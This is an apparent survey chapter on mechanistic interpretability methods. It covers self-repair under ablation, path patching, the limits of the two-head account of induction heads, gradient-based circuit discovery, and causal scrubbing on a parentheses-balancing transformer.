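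*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares the direct and total effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit after ablating the layer and recomputing the later layers. On most prompts the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger, since removing a layer should also harm the layers that read from it.

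In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's logit, but lower it less when an attention layer has stopped raising it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

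A toy example from McGrath and colleagues shows why a zero total effect is ambiguous. Let *u* be the input, let *x* normally equal *u*, and let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*). Two different functions make ablating *x* harmless:

- **Erasure**, with *f* = −*x*. The output is always 0, so *x* never had any influence on it.
- **Self-repair**, with *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise. Normally *x* supplies the whole output, and *f* steps in only when *x* is missing.

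An ablation test gives the same null result in both cases. In the second, the component was doing all of the work.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single heads on ordinary text. If $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect, they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

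If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, its self-repair is 0.3. In models of several families and sizes, many heads in later layers had some self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. It was usually smaller than the head's original effect. When it was larger, as sometimes happened, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

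Part of it comes from the rescaling step that researchers usually leave out of the equations. Before the conversion to logits, the network divides the final vector by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to make the vector shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything else in the vector counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

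If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's logit of 15, and removing the head shortens the vector by about 2%, so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The measured drop is less than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has behaved differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The distortion is worst with zero ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had contributed positively to it.

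Some of the rest comes from a few neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less after it is removed, as the MLP layers do in the Chinchilla model. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small may not be backups, since Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. They tentatively suggest that several heads can do the job, and the earliest one to do it also leaves a sign that the job is done. Ablating that head would remove the sign, so the next head would act. They also note contrary evidence, including their impression that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be subject to self-repair.

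Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output even when nothing is ablated. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, and the correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's output. In such a model, ablating a layer should also remove much of the correction to it, so the total effect should be smaller than the direct effect even if no other component takes over the layer's function. GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show this pattern, so backup and correction are at least partly separate.

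A null result from ablation therefore doesn't prove that a component is unused. Researchers can check by measuring the component's direct effect, by holding the rescaling factor fixed, or by ablating the component together with the later heads that might replace it. The problem is less serious for a circuit that only has to include the important parts, because a very important head can usually still be detected after losing 70% of its apparent effect. However, heads near the threshold for inclusion can be wrongly left out.

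### Causes that single interventions miss

Mueller traces these problems to an old difficulty with counterfactual theories of causation, under which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this definition neither one caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption. Backup heads are an example of preemption.

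Mueller writes that in a case of preemption, ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup. This is true of the measured cases because the backup only partly compensates for the ablated component. If the backup compensated fully, ablating either component alone would change nothing, so ablation would miss both and a researcher would have no reason to ablate them together.

Strict overdetermination, where either of two components is enough for the full effect, as in the OR circuit, may be rare. Mueller says that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the contributions of components with the same effect usually add up, so removing one leaves a measurable gap. When either component is enough, removing only one leaves no gap, but denoising would find both. This is one reason Mueller recommends both suppressing a component where it is active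 and activating it where it is not.

Carefully chosen inputs can also separate redundant causes. The docstring model seems to have a second method of counting the lines and predicting the third argument after the third "param". The researchers added extra arguments to the definition so that counting would give the wrong answer, which let them study the matching method alone.

Another difficulty is that causal dependence is not always transitive. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a head can change what a later head does, and the later head can affect the answer, without the first head affecting the answer.

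A search that keeps only components that affect the final output will therefore leave out parts of the explanation. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists, predicting "4" after items 1 to 3. The circuit contained an attention feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search to explain the feature's activity instead of the model's prediction, and found first-layer features for particular numbers, second-layer features for lists of numbers, and third-layer features for increasing sequences.

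## Path patching, and what it showed about induction heads

According to the induction explanation, a previous-token head affects an induction head through the induction head's key at B's position. Patching the previous-token head's whole output can't test this, because that output also enters the induction head's value at B and the other heads in the second layer. At the second A, the previous-token head's output also enters the induction head's query and the final logits. Patching the whole output combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effects through later components, so if the prediction gets worse, any of these routes could be responsible.

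Path patching separates them by changing what travels along chosen routes while every other route keeps its original values.

### Patching one route between two heads

Wang and colleagues introduced the method in their study of the two-name task and used it to find which earlier heads affect the Name Mover Heads' queries. The earlier head is the sender and the later one is the receiver. Testing whether a sender affects a receiver's query takes four runs:

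1. Run the model on the reference input and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the reference input with the sender's counterfactual output in place, and hold all other components before the receiver at their saved values. Record the query that the receiver now computes.
4. Run it on the reference input again and overwrite only the receiver's query with the recorded one. Let everything after the receiver run as usual, and measure the behaviour.

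Let *x* be the vector the receiver reads on the reference input, and let *s* and *s*′ be the sender's outputs on the reference and counterfactual inputs. Because the third run holds everything else fixed, the recorded query is (leaving out the rescaling)

$$q' = (x - s + s')\,W_Q.$$

In the fourth run the sender's output is back to normal, so the change can reach the prediction only through the receiver's query. The same runs can test the receiver's keys or values, with the sender's output patched at the positions the receiver attends to. If there are MLP layers between the two heads, researchers can hold them fixed to test only the direct connection, or let them recompute in the third run to include routes through them as well.

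### Giving every route its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of routes. Their running example is a network with two functions, and some numbers make it concrete:

$$f_0(x) = 2x, \qquad f_1(a) = \max(0,\, a - 4), \qquad A = f_0(x) + x, \qquad y = f_1(A) + A.$$

With 1 as the reference input, *A* is 3, which is too small to activate $f_1$, so *y* is 3. With 3 as the counterfactual input, *A* is 9, $f_1$ gives 5, and *y* is 14.

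Patching $f_0$ everywhere makes it output 6 instead of 2, while *x* stays at 1. *A* rises to 7, $f_1$ gives 3, and *y* is 10, an increase of 7. This increase mixes two effects because *A* goes both into $f_1$ and straight to the output.

To separate them, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy any part of the graph that has more than one reader, until every copy has only one. *A* has two readers, so it becomes two copies. Each copy of *A* uses *x* twice, once through $f_0$ and once directly, which makes four copies of the input:

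$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

With the same number in all four places, this is the original network. A researcher can now put the counterfactual input into one route at a time:

| Route that receives 3 instead of 1 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Input straight to output ($x_0$) | 5 | 2 |
| Through $f_0$ to output ($x_1$) | 7 | 4 |
| Input to $f_1$ ($x_2$) | 4 | 1 |
| Through $f_0$ to $f_1$ ($x_3$) | 6 | 3 |

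Patching $f_0$ everywhere raises the output by 7, with 4 coming from its direct route and 3 from its route through $f_1$. The four separate changes add up to 10, but changing all four inputs together raises the output by 11. Since $f_1$ does nothing until *A* passes 4, the first unit of any increase from 3 has no effect, and testing the two routes into $f_1$ separately loses that unit twice instead of once. The effects of separate routes therefore don't add up in general, and an explanation that involves several routes should be tested on all of them together.

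### Scoring an explanation

To test an explanation in this form, a researcher divides all the routes into important and unimportant ones. If $G_T$ is the copied network with *N* routes, $x_r$ the reference input and $x_c$ the counterfactual input, the test computes

$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_1, \dots, x_N), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if route } i \text{ is important} \\ x_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

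If the explanation is right, this output should match the original network's output $G(x_r)$. The average unexplained effect (AUE) measures the mismatch with some measure of difference δ. Dividing it by the average total effect (ATE), which comes from giving every route the counterfactual input, produces a percentage:

$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big), \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)$$

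$$\text{proportion explained} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}\right) \times 100\%$$

In the example, suppose someone claims that every route matters except the one from $f_0$ to $f_1$. The unexplained effect is 3 and the total effect is 11, so the explanation scores 73%. An explanation scores below zero if its unexplained effect is larger than the total effect of replacing the whole input.

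All the unimportant routes receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three heads compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. If the heads share a counterfactual, the average is a value the network would normally produce on that input, but if each head gets a different one, the average may never occur normally, and later components could respond to it strangely. Sharing the input also lets two routes cancel. If $f_0(x)$ were roughly −*x*, changing either its route or the direct route alone would make that route look important, but changing both together would have almost no effect.

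Two choices can make a score misleadingly high. One is to average the errors before taking their size. If the toy network's inputs 1 and 3 swap roles, the route through $f_1$ changes the output by −4 instead of +3. Across the two cases, the average size of the change is 3.5, but the average change is only −0.5, so the route would seem nearly irrelevant. This cancellation is sometimes useful. In a study of prompts asking which of two animals is bigger, adding prompts that ask which is smaller averages out the distracting effect of a component that favours common words.

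The other choice is the baseline. Suppose a model is nearly always right, and giving it the wrong input raises its loss by 10. An explanation with an unexplained effect of 1 then scores 90%, even though a loss of 1 means the correct answer gets a probability of only 37%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with uniform guessing in such cases. For a question with two options, guessing has a loss of 0.69, so the same explanation would score below zero.

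### The minimal routes for induction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the induction explanation in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. The model uses positional embeddings in queries and keys but not values, so they never reach the residual stream. Head 0.0 was the presumed previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the presumed induction heads.

They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 ordinary web texts that the model had not seen in training, and scored each explanation by the absolute change in loss on each token. For the baseline, they fed both induction heads a random other text, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. An explanation that scores 0% is therefore no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and one that scored 100% would reproduce the original loss on every token.

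One of their examples is a song lyric, "I missed you so bad I missed you so", which the model correctly continues with "bad". Under the minimal explanation, the induction heads' value at "bad" and their query at the last "so" depend only on those tokens' embeddings, and their key at "bad" depends only on the previous-token head. The researchers didn't require this head to attend to the previous token, so the key could include information from any token the head attended to.

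They tested these claims separately and then together. Next they added routes on which a first-layer head reads the same token and passes it on:

| Input to the induction heads | Minimal routes | With the same tokens through all first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The minimal routes together account for little more than a quarter of what the induction heads do. The improvement in the last column is large, but it changes the explanation less than its size suggests. Several first-layer heads attend partly from a token to itself, and that part of their output is a transformed copy of the token's embedding. The induction heads seem to have adapted to reading this copy along with the original. So the explanation was wrong that the query and value come straight from the embeddings, but roughly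 right that they mainly carry the identity of the current token.

The result for the key hardly improved when the researchers let every first-layer head contribute, but only with information about the token just before "bad". The small gain suggested that earlier tokens matter too, as did the attention maps, which showed head 0.6 attending to several recent tokens. When the researchers let the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, the shortest window that worked well, the joint score rose from 48.6% to 55.2%. In the lyric, the heads could then match "missed you so" with the earlier "missed you so", instead of matching only "so". The claim about information fails here as well, because the key carries more than the identity of one previous token.

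### The parroting head

These routes covered everything that induction should need, but nearly half of the effect was still missing. To find the rest, the researchers looked at individual texts. They sampled many counterfactuals for each text and marked the tokens where the loss rose or fell.

In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, the patched model did worse on words like "Newport" when they had appeared before. Induction would help predict these words only if the word before them had also appeared earlier. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means making a token a more likely prediction just because it has already appeared. The head attends to words that tend to repeat, such as "Brazil" and "UFC", whatever the current token is, and raises their logits.

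Parroting needs so little information that a head in a one-layer model could do it. The key only has to identify the token at its own position, and the query need not depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly do this general kind of copying, judging by a summary measure of their weights.

Allowing head 1.5's keys to depend on the token at their own position raised the score to 73.5%. Two subsets of the data also support the parroting hypothesis. Before this last addition, the explanation accounted for about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction is helpful, but only 46% on less common words that had already appeared. (These two percentages use separate baselines, so they don't fit on the same scale as the others.)

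A mean absolute change in loss of about 0.19 per token remains unexplained, and these heads may do other things nobody has described. The starting score of 28.2% was low partly because the test covered everything the two heads do on ordinary text, including parroting, which the induction explanation was never meant to describe. But the failures of the query and key routes concern induction itself.

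### An earlier test by causal scrubbing

In 2022, researchers had tested the same explanation by causal scrubbing, a related method that swaps internal values between inputs an explanation treats as equivalent. Their model had the same design, and the same three heads stood out. They looked only at predictions after tokens where induction tends to be more useful than knowing which word usually comes next. On these, the loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads read another text. The scores are the percentage of this gap of 0.053 that each version of the explanation recovers:

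| What the induction heads may read | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal routes | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Current or previous token through all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads replaced by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
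| Exceptions added for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The third row fell short because the test took the first-layer heads' attention weights from a different text. This matters because some of those weights depend a lot on the text. For example, head 0.2 attends from the word "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic" in the passage. Weights from another text would put that attention on unrelated words.

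Leaving three such heads and the previous-token head intact raised the score to 91%, but made the explanation vaguer because it now allowed these heads to do anything. The three heads had complicated attention maps, but the researchers found a simple rule for what they did. In the first layer of this model, a value depends only on the token, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to the current one. When the researchers replaced each head's output with what it would produce if it always attended to the current token, the score was still 86%.

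The previous-token head's exceptions account for the last three points. When "I've" is written with a curly apostrophe, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, the head attends from "ve" past the apostrophe to "I". When the previous token is "a" or "an", the head tends to attend two tokens back. The researchers used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and allowed swaps only within each group. They acknowledged that this rule was still wrong in some cases.

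The two studies agree that the minimal explanation is inadequate, that first-layer heads pass on transformed copies of tokens, and that the match covers about three tokens. Their percentages are not comparable:

- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored all tokens, including those where the induction heads do something other than induction. The scrubbing study selected tokens for which induction is useful.
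- Path patching used the absolute change in loss on each token, so a change for the better counted as an error. At "Newport Folk … Newport", for example, the original model wrongly predicts "Folk". The patched model was worse at induction and therefore did better on the actual next word, "Jazz". The scrubbing study compared average losses, so such a gain could offset a failure elsewhere.
- The hypotheses also differ. In the scrubbing study, the minimal key could carry only what the previous-token head would copy from the previous token, with attention weights from another text. In the path patching study, the head could use its real attention weights and any earlier token. The stricter claim nevertheless got the higher score, 79% against about 53%, which shows how much the data and the measure matter.

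### The reply from the original authors

One of the framework's authors replied in an online discussion that they had always expected richer matching, and the original paper supports this. Elhage and colleagues described the two-head version as "the minimal way to create an induction head" and added that other two-layer models develop a head that attends further back, presumably to match longer patterns. Some of the induction researchers guessed the 35% result roughly right when the scrubbing researchers asked them to. The same author also pointed out that the framework had introduced induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was not surprising.

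The reply distinguished a head that has been described wrongly from a head that does several unrelated things. If a neuron that supposedly detects golden retrievers turns out to detect floppy ears, it still does one thing, and only the description was wrong. Finding that a head matches three tokens instead of one corrects its description in the same way. The other participant accepted that the scrubbing results were not really evidence of unrelated functions. Parroting is harder to classify because it shares the copying step with induction but needs no match. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that matching and copying are relatively separate.

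The author did concede one mistake, which was that a software bug had misled them about the two-layer model in the framework paper. The published correction, signed by Chris Olah, explains what happened. Elhage and colleagues had measured how strongly each first-layer head connects to each second-layer head by multiplying their weight matrices and taking the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To save time, their library moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. This is safe for some quantities, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, let

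$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both *PQ* and *QP* have a trace of 0, but the norm of *PQ* is 0 and the norm of *QP* is 1.

The faulty calculation accidentally measured how much an induction head's query reads from the part of the residual stream that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads should score highly on this measure. The calculation also filtered out most other connections, so the diagram showed only one important first-layer head and left out the one that attends to the last several tokens.

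The defence is fair, because the paper never presented the minimal mechanism as the only one. But it did conclude, from a calculation on the weights, that one model used the minimal mechanism, and this was wrong. An experiment that blocked all the other routes would probably have exposed the mistake, since it would also have blocked the head missing from that explanation.

### Two definitions of an induction head

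Part of the confusion comes from the term "induction head", which has two definitions. On the mechanistic definition, an induction head is the later head in the two-head mechanism, which finds B because an earlier head has written "the previous token was A" there. On the behavioural definition, from Olsson and colleagues, it is any head that attends and copies as an induction head should on repeated random tokens, whatever the mechanism. A head that fits the mechanistic definition should also fit the behavioural one, but the reverse does not follow. Finding a behavioural induction head in the 28th layer of a large model therefore does not show how it works, and even in a two-layer model the minimal mechanism leaves a lot out.

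It is common to introduce induction heads as the two-head mechanism and then cite evidence that they account for much of what large models learn from context, but that evidence concerns heads chosen by their behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that the two heads are sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones. Their first claim is true in the sense that such a pair can perform induction, but the pair does not account for everything induction heads do in the two-layer models that researchers have tested.

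The behavioural definition is popular because it is easy to measure. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a sequence of *N* = 1,000 common tokens, repeated once, and gives each head the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1}.$$

This score is the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first, so it doesn't measure copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training texts that shaped them, found that a score based only on matching was worse at identifying those texts than one that also covered what the head writes.

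Since the score is continuous, researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the heads and cuts the list where the scores level off, but excludes heads below 0.1 and always keeps those above 0.3. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) instead requires a head to be in the top 5% for both matching and copying. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of 1,024 heads qualify, whereas two or three would be expected to qualify by chance if the two scores were unrelated. About 51 heads are in the top 5% for each score, so most of the heads that are best at matching are not among the best at copying.

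Heads that meet the behavioural definition can do different things on real text. In GPT-2 small, two Name Mover Heads and two heads that Wang and colleagues call induction heads are all in the top 10% for both matching and copying. Yet in the two-name task, the Name Mover Heads write the answer, while the induction heads help provide information about which name to avoid. Some of the heads that Olsson and colleagues studied attend to the corresponding word when a text repeats a sentence in another language, which can't be seen from their behaviour on random tokens. The induction score also misses some heads in GPT-2 small that researchers found to depend heavily on distant text.

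A high score does not show how much a head matters either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small models, where chance is about 0.011. Models with higher top scores tended to benefit more from context, but with only eight models the relationship was not statistically significant. In Pythia-70M, zero-ablating the top head lowered a measure of copying from context by 1.41, and zero-ablating the MLP layer beside it lowered the measure by 2.16. The minimal explanation includes no role for MLP layers. But the larger drop does not establish that the MLP layer does the copying, because setting a whole layer to zero can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons.

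*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found that the best heads scored close to 1 in models with 130 million and 500 million parameters, but well below 0.5 in a model with 1 billion. Ablating the top 2% of heads in each layer still hurt learning from context more than ablating the same number of random heads. So heads with high scores matter, but the size of the score is a poor guide to how much a model relies on them.

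None of these 2025 and 2026 results traces the routes into the heads in question, so the mechanistic explanation remains largely untested in larger models. The limited evidence suggests a more complicated circuit than a single pair of heads. A study of how induction heads form during training found that several previous-token heads feed several induction heads, in a many-to-many pattern.

### Choosing the counterfactual in GPT-2

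Path patching also works on models with MLP layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. To find which heads use the first number, they replaced everything passing through each of the 144 heads, one head at a time, with values from a prompt containing a different number.

They compared this with adding random noise to the number's embedding, which affected more heads, including 5.6 and 6.1. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Noisy input to head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, and noisy input to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. With input from a different number, it stayed at 88.0% and 88.3%. These heads probably help the model recognize that there is a number before the hyphen, information that noise destroys but a different number preserves. Both results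 are correct, but only the result from using a different number helps identify which heads use the number's value.

The researchers also built an explanation automatically by adding heads in order of their individual effect. Two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight recovered 98.0%. This method is quick and gives a starting point, but it can rank heads low if they matter only in combination.

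### Cost and gradient approximations

The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then pass through or skip the MLP. That makes 26 options per layer and 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, routes, before counting positions or separating queries, keys and values. Testing one explanation is still feasible because every route has only two possible inputs, so the software can compute each intermediate value once and reuse it. Searching for an explanation takes much more computation, since each connection needs its own experiment.

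Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe a common shortcut, edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a connection from component *u* to component *v* on a metric *M* as

$$M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{original}) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are *u*'s outputs on the reference and counterfactual inputs, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient, meaning how much *M* changes for a tiny change in *v*'s input. Estimating every connection takes only one run on each input and one backward pass for the gradients.

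The estimate assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a tiny one. On the toy network's route from $f_0$ to $f_1$, with reference input 1, the output of $f_0$ changes by 4. But $f_1$ is inactive at *A* = 3, so its gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is 0, while the true effect is 3. With reference input 3, the gradient is 1 and the estimate of −4 is correct.

Induction heads are prone to this problem. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head attends confidently to a token, its softmax is saturated, so the gradient on the key is small. At an attention weight of 0.99, the weight changes by only about 0.01 per unit of change in the score. A gradient method could therefore underrate the connection that determines where the head attends, even though replacing the key could remove the attention altogether.

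### Separating positions

Many automatic methods also add up a connection's effects over all positions. If a connection has an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the search discards it. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' task. When they prevented effects at different positions from cancelling, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% when they kept the same method and changed the examples. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position instead of by the sum changed 17.5%.

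Their alternative scores each position separately, and when a head attends from one position to another, it gives separate scores to the query at the first position and the key and value at the second. These correspond to the three ways that heads combine. The method replaces one of these vectors, recomputes the head's softmax and output exactly, and uses the gradient only to estimate how that output affects the rest of the network. This avoids the saturation problem inside the head, though later components can still cause errors.

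Positions are harder to compare when texts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. A language model can choose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should give a later year, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

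### What path patching cannot prove

A perfect score shows that the chosen routes are sufficient on the tested inputs, but the network may also use others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three determine the result, so an explanation that names three scores as perfectly as one that names all five. A researcher who prefers short explanations would choose the first and leave out two working components.

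The score also depends on the inputs. If the toy network only receives numbers between 0 and 1, *A* never exceeds 3 and $f_1$ never activates. An explanation without $f_1$ would score 100% on these inputs but fail on an input of 2. Even on the intended inputs, a sample can miss rare cases that use a different mechanism. Ruling them out completely would require testing every possible input.

Path patching does not test what information a route carries, either. When the three-token window improved the induction explanation, the test allowed the keys to contain any information about those tokens. They could have held all three identities, an average of them, or only the fact that one of the tokens was a name. Distinguishing these possibilities requires replacing the value the route carries with one from another text that matches on the supposed information and differs in everything else.

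## Causal scrubbing: testing what information a component carries

Causal scrubbing makes this kind of replacement throughout a network. The explanation has to state which fact each part carries. If nothing else about the parts matters, the network should perform as well after the replacements as before. The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

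### How the swaps work

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, explains the procedure with a small network that reads three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. Under the explanation being tested, part A carries whether the first number is above 3, part B carries whether the second is, and part D combines them. Part C also feeds into D but is supposed to be irrelevant.

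Take (5, 6, 7) as the reference input, for which the right answer is yes. One round of the test could go like this:

1. For D, pick a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) that the first number is above 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, pick one that agrees that the second number is not above 3, such as (2, 3, 6).
3. Give A the 4 from its input, but fill in the other two numbers from a random input, because the explanation says A doesn't need them. Do the same for B with its 3.
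4. Take C's value from another random input.
5. Compute D from these values and score the network's answer against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The network never processes the reference input itself. The average loss over many rounds gives a score, again the percentage of a loss gap that the explanation recovers. Here the gap is between the network's normal loss and its loss when its outputs are randomly reassigned to other inputs.

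This tests only whether inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent are interchangeable, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is a weaker claim than "A represents whether the first number is above 3". A part whose output never changed would also pass, since swapping it does nothing. A perfect score therefore means the behaviour needs no more than the stated fact from that part, but it might need less. To check, researchers can make the part's swaps completely random and see whether the score falls.

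### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An older line of work, on causal abstraction, also tests changes that should alter the output. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its parts correspond to parts of the network, and changing corresponding parts in corresponding ways has the same effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this idea as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

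Researchers check it with an interchange intervention, in which they make the same activation patch in the network and in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. In the example above, suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 7) and A's value comes from (2, 0, 4). The algorithm's answer changes from yes to no, so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap at A because the two inputs differ on the fact that A supposedly carries. It makes only swaps that should be harmless, and as many of them in a single run as the explanation allows.

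Both methods need an explanation to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong correspondences may miss the actual causal structure.

### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a transformer that its researchers thought they largely understood. The network has three layers with two attention heads each and classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has no causal mask, so it can produce its classification at a start token before the string. On random strings, its accuracy is 99.99%.

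A simple algorithm for the task reads the string from right to left, adding one for each ")" and subtracting one for each "(". A balanced string passes two tests:

- **Count test:** the total ends at zero, so there are equal numbers of "(" and ")".
- **Horizon test:** the total never falls below zero.

For example, "())" fails only the count test, ")(" fails only the horizon test, and "(()" fails both.

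The researchers thought the network did this with proportions instead of running totals. Let $p_i$ be the share of "(" among the parentheses from position *i* to the end. A sequence passes the count test if $p_1 = 0.5$, and it passes the horizon test if $p_i \leq 0.5$ at every position.

Their reasons came largely from attention. From an open parenthesis, head 0.0 attends roughly evenly to that position and everything after it. Its values for "(" and ")" point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. If we call these values $h_{(}$ and $h_{)}$, the head writes approximately

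$$p_i\,h_{(} + (1 - p_i)\,h_{)},$$

which encodes $p_i$. The MLP layers could then turn this proportion into a pass or fail at each position.

The proportion covers the whole string only at the first parenthesis. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 appeared to copy information from that position to the start token, so the researchers assigned them the count test. Head 2.1 draws on all positions and attends mostly to those where the horizon test fails, so they assigned it the horizon test.

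### The plot that disagreed

The researchers also estimated how strongly heads 2.0 and 2.1 pushed the answer towards "balanced" on each string. For each head, they kept its output on that string and replaced everything else that reaches the final step with values from random strings. If each head performed only its own test, a plot of the two estimates would show four clearly separated clusters.

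The results were as expected for balanced strings and for strings that failed only the count test. But head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test, although these strings have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Head 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" on strings that failed both tests.

Part of the discrepancy came from strings that start with ")". These can never be balanced, and head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on them even when the counts of "(" and ")" were equal. The researchers therefore revised their claim to include both checks, so that heads 1.0 and 2.0 test whether the counts are equal and whether the string starts with "(".

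### What scrubbing found

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count test in heads 1.0 and 2.0, horizon test in head 2.1 | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count test also requires an opening "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Revised count test, computed from head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Horizon test computed separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
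| The same, with a corrected proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Adding the opening "(" to the explanation halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. The test can no longer replace head 2.0's output on a balanced string with its output on a string like ")(()", where the head pushes towards "unbalanced".

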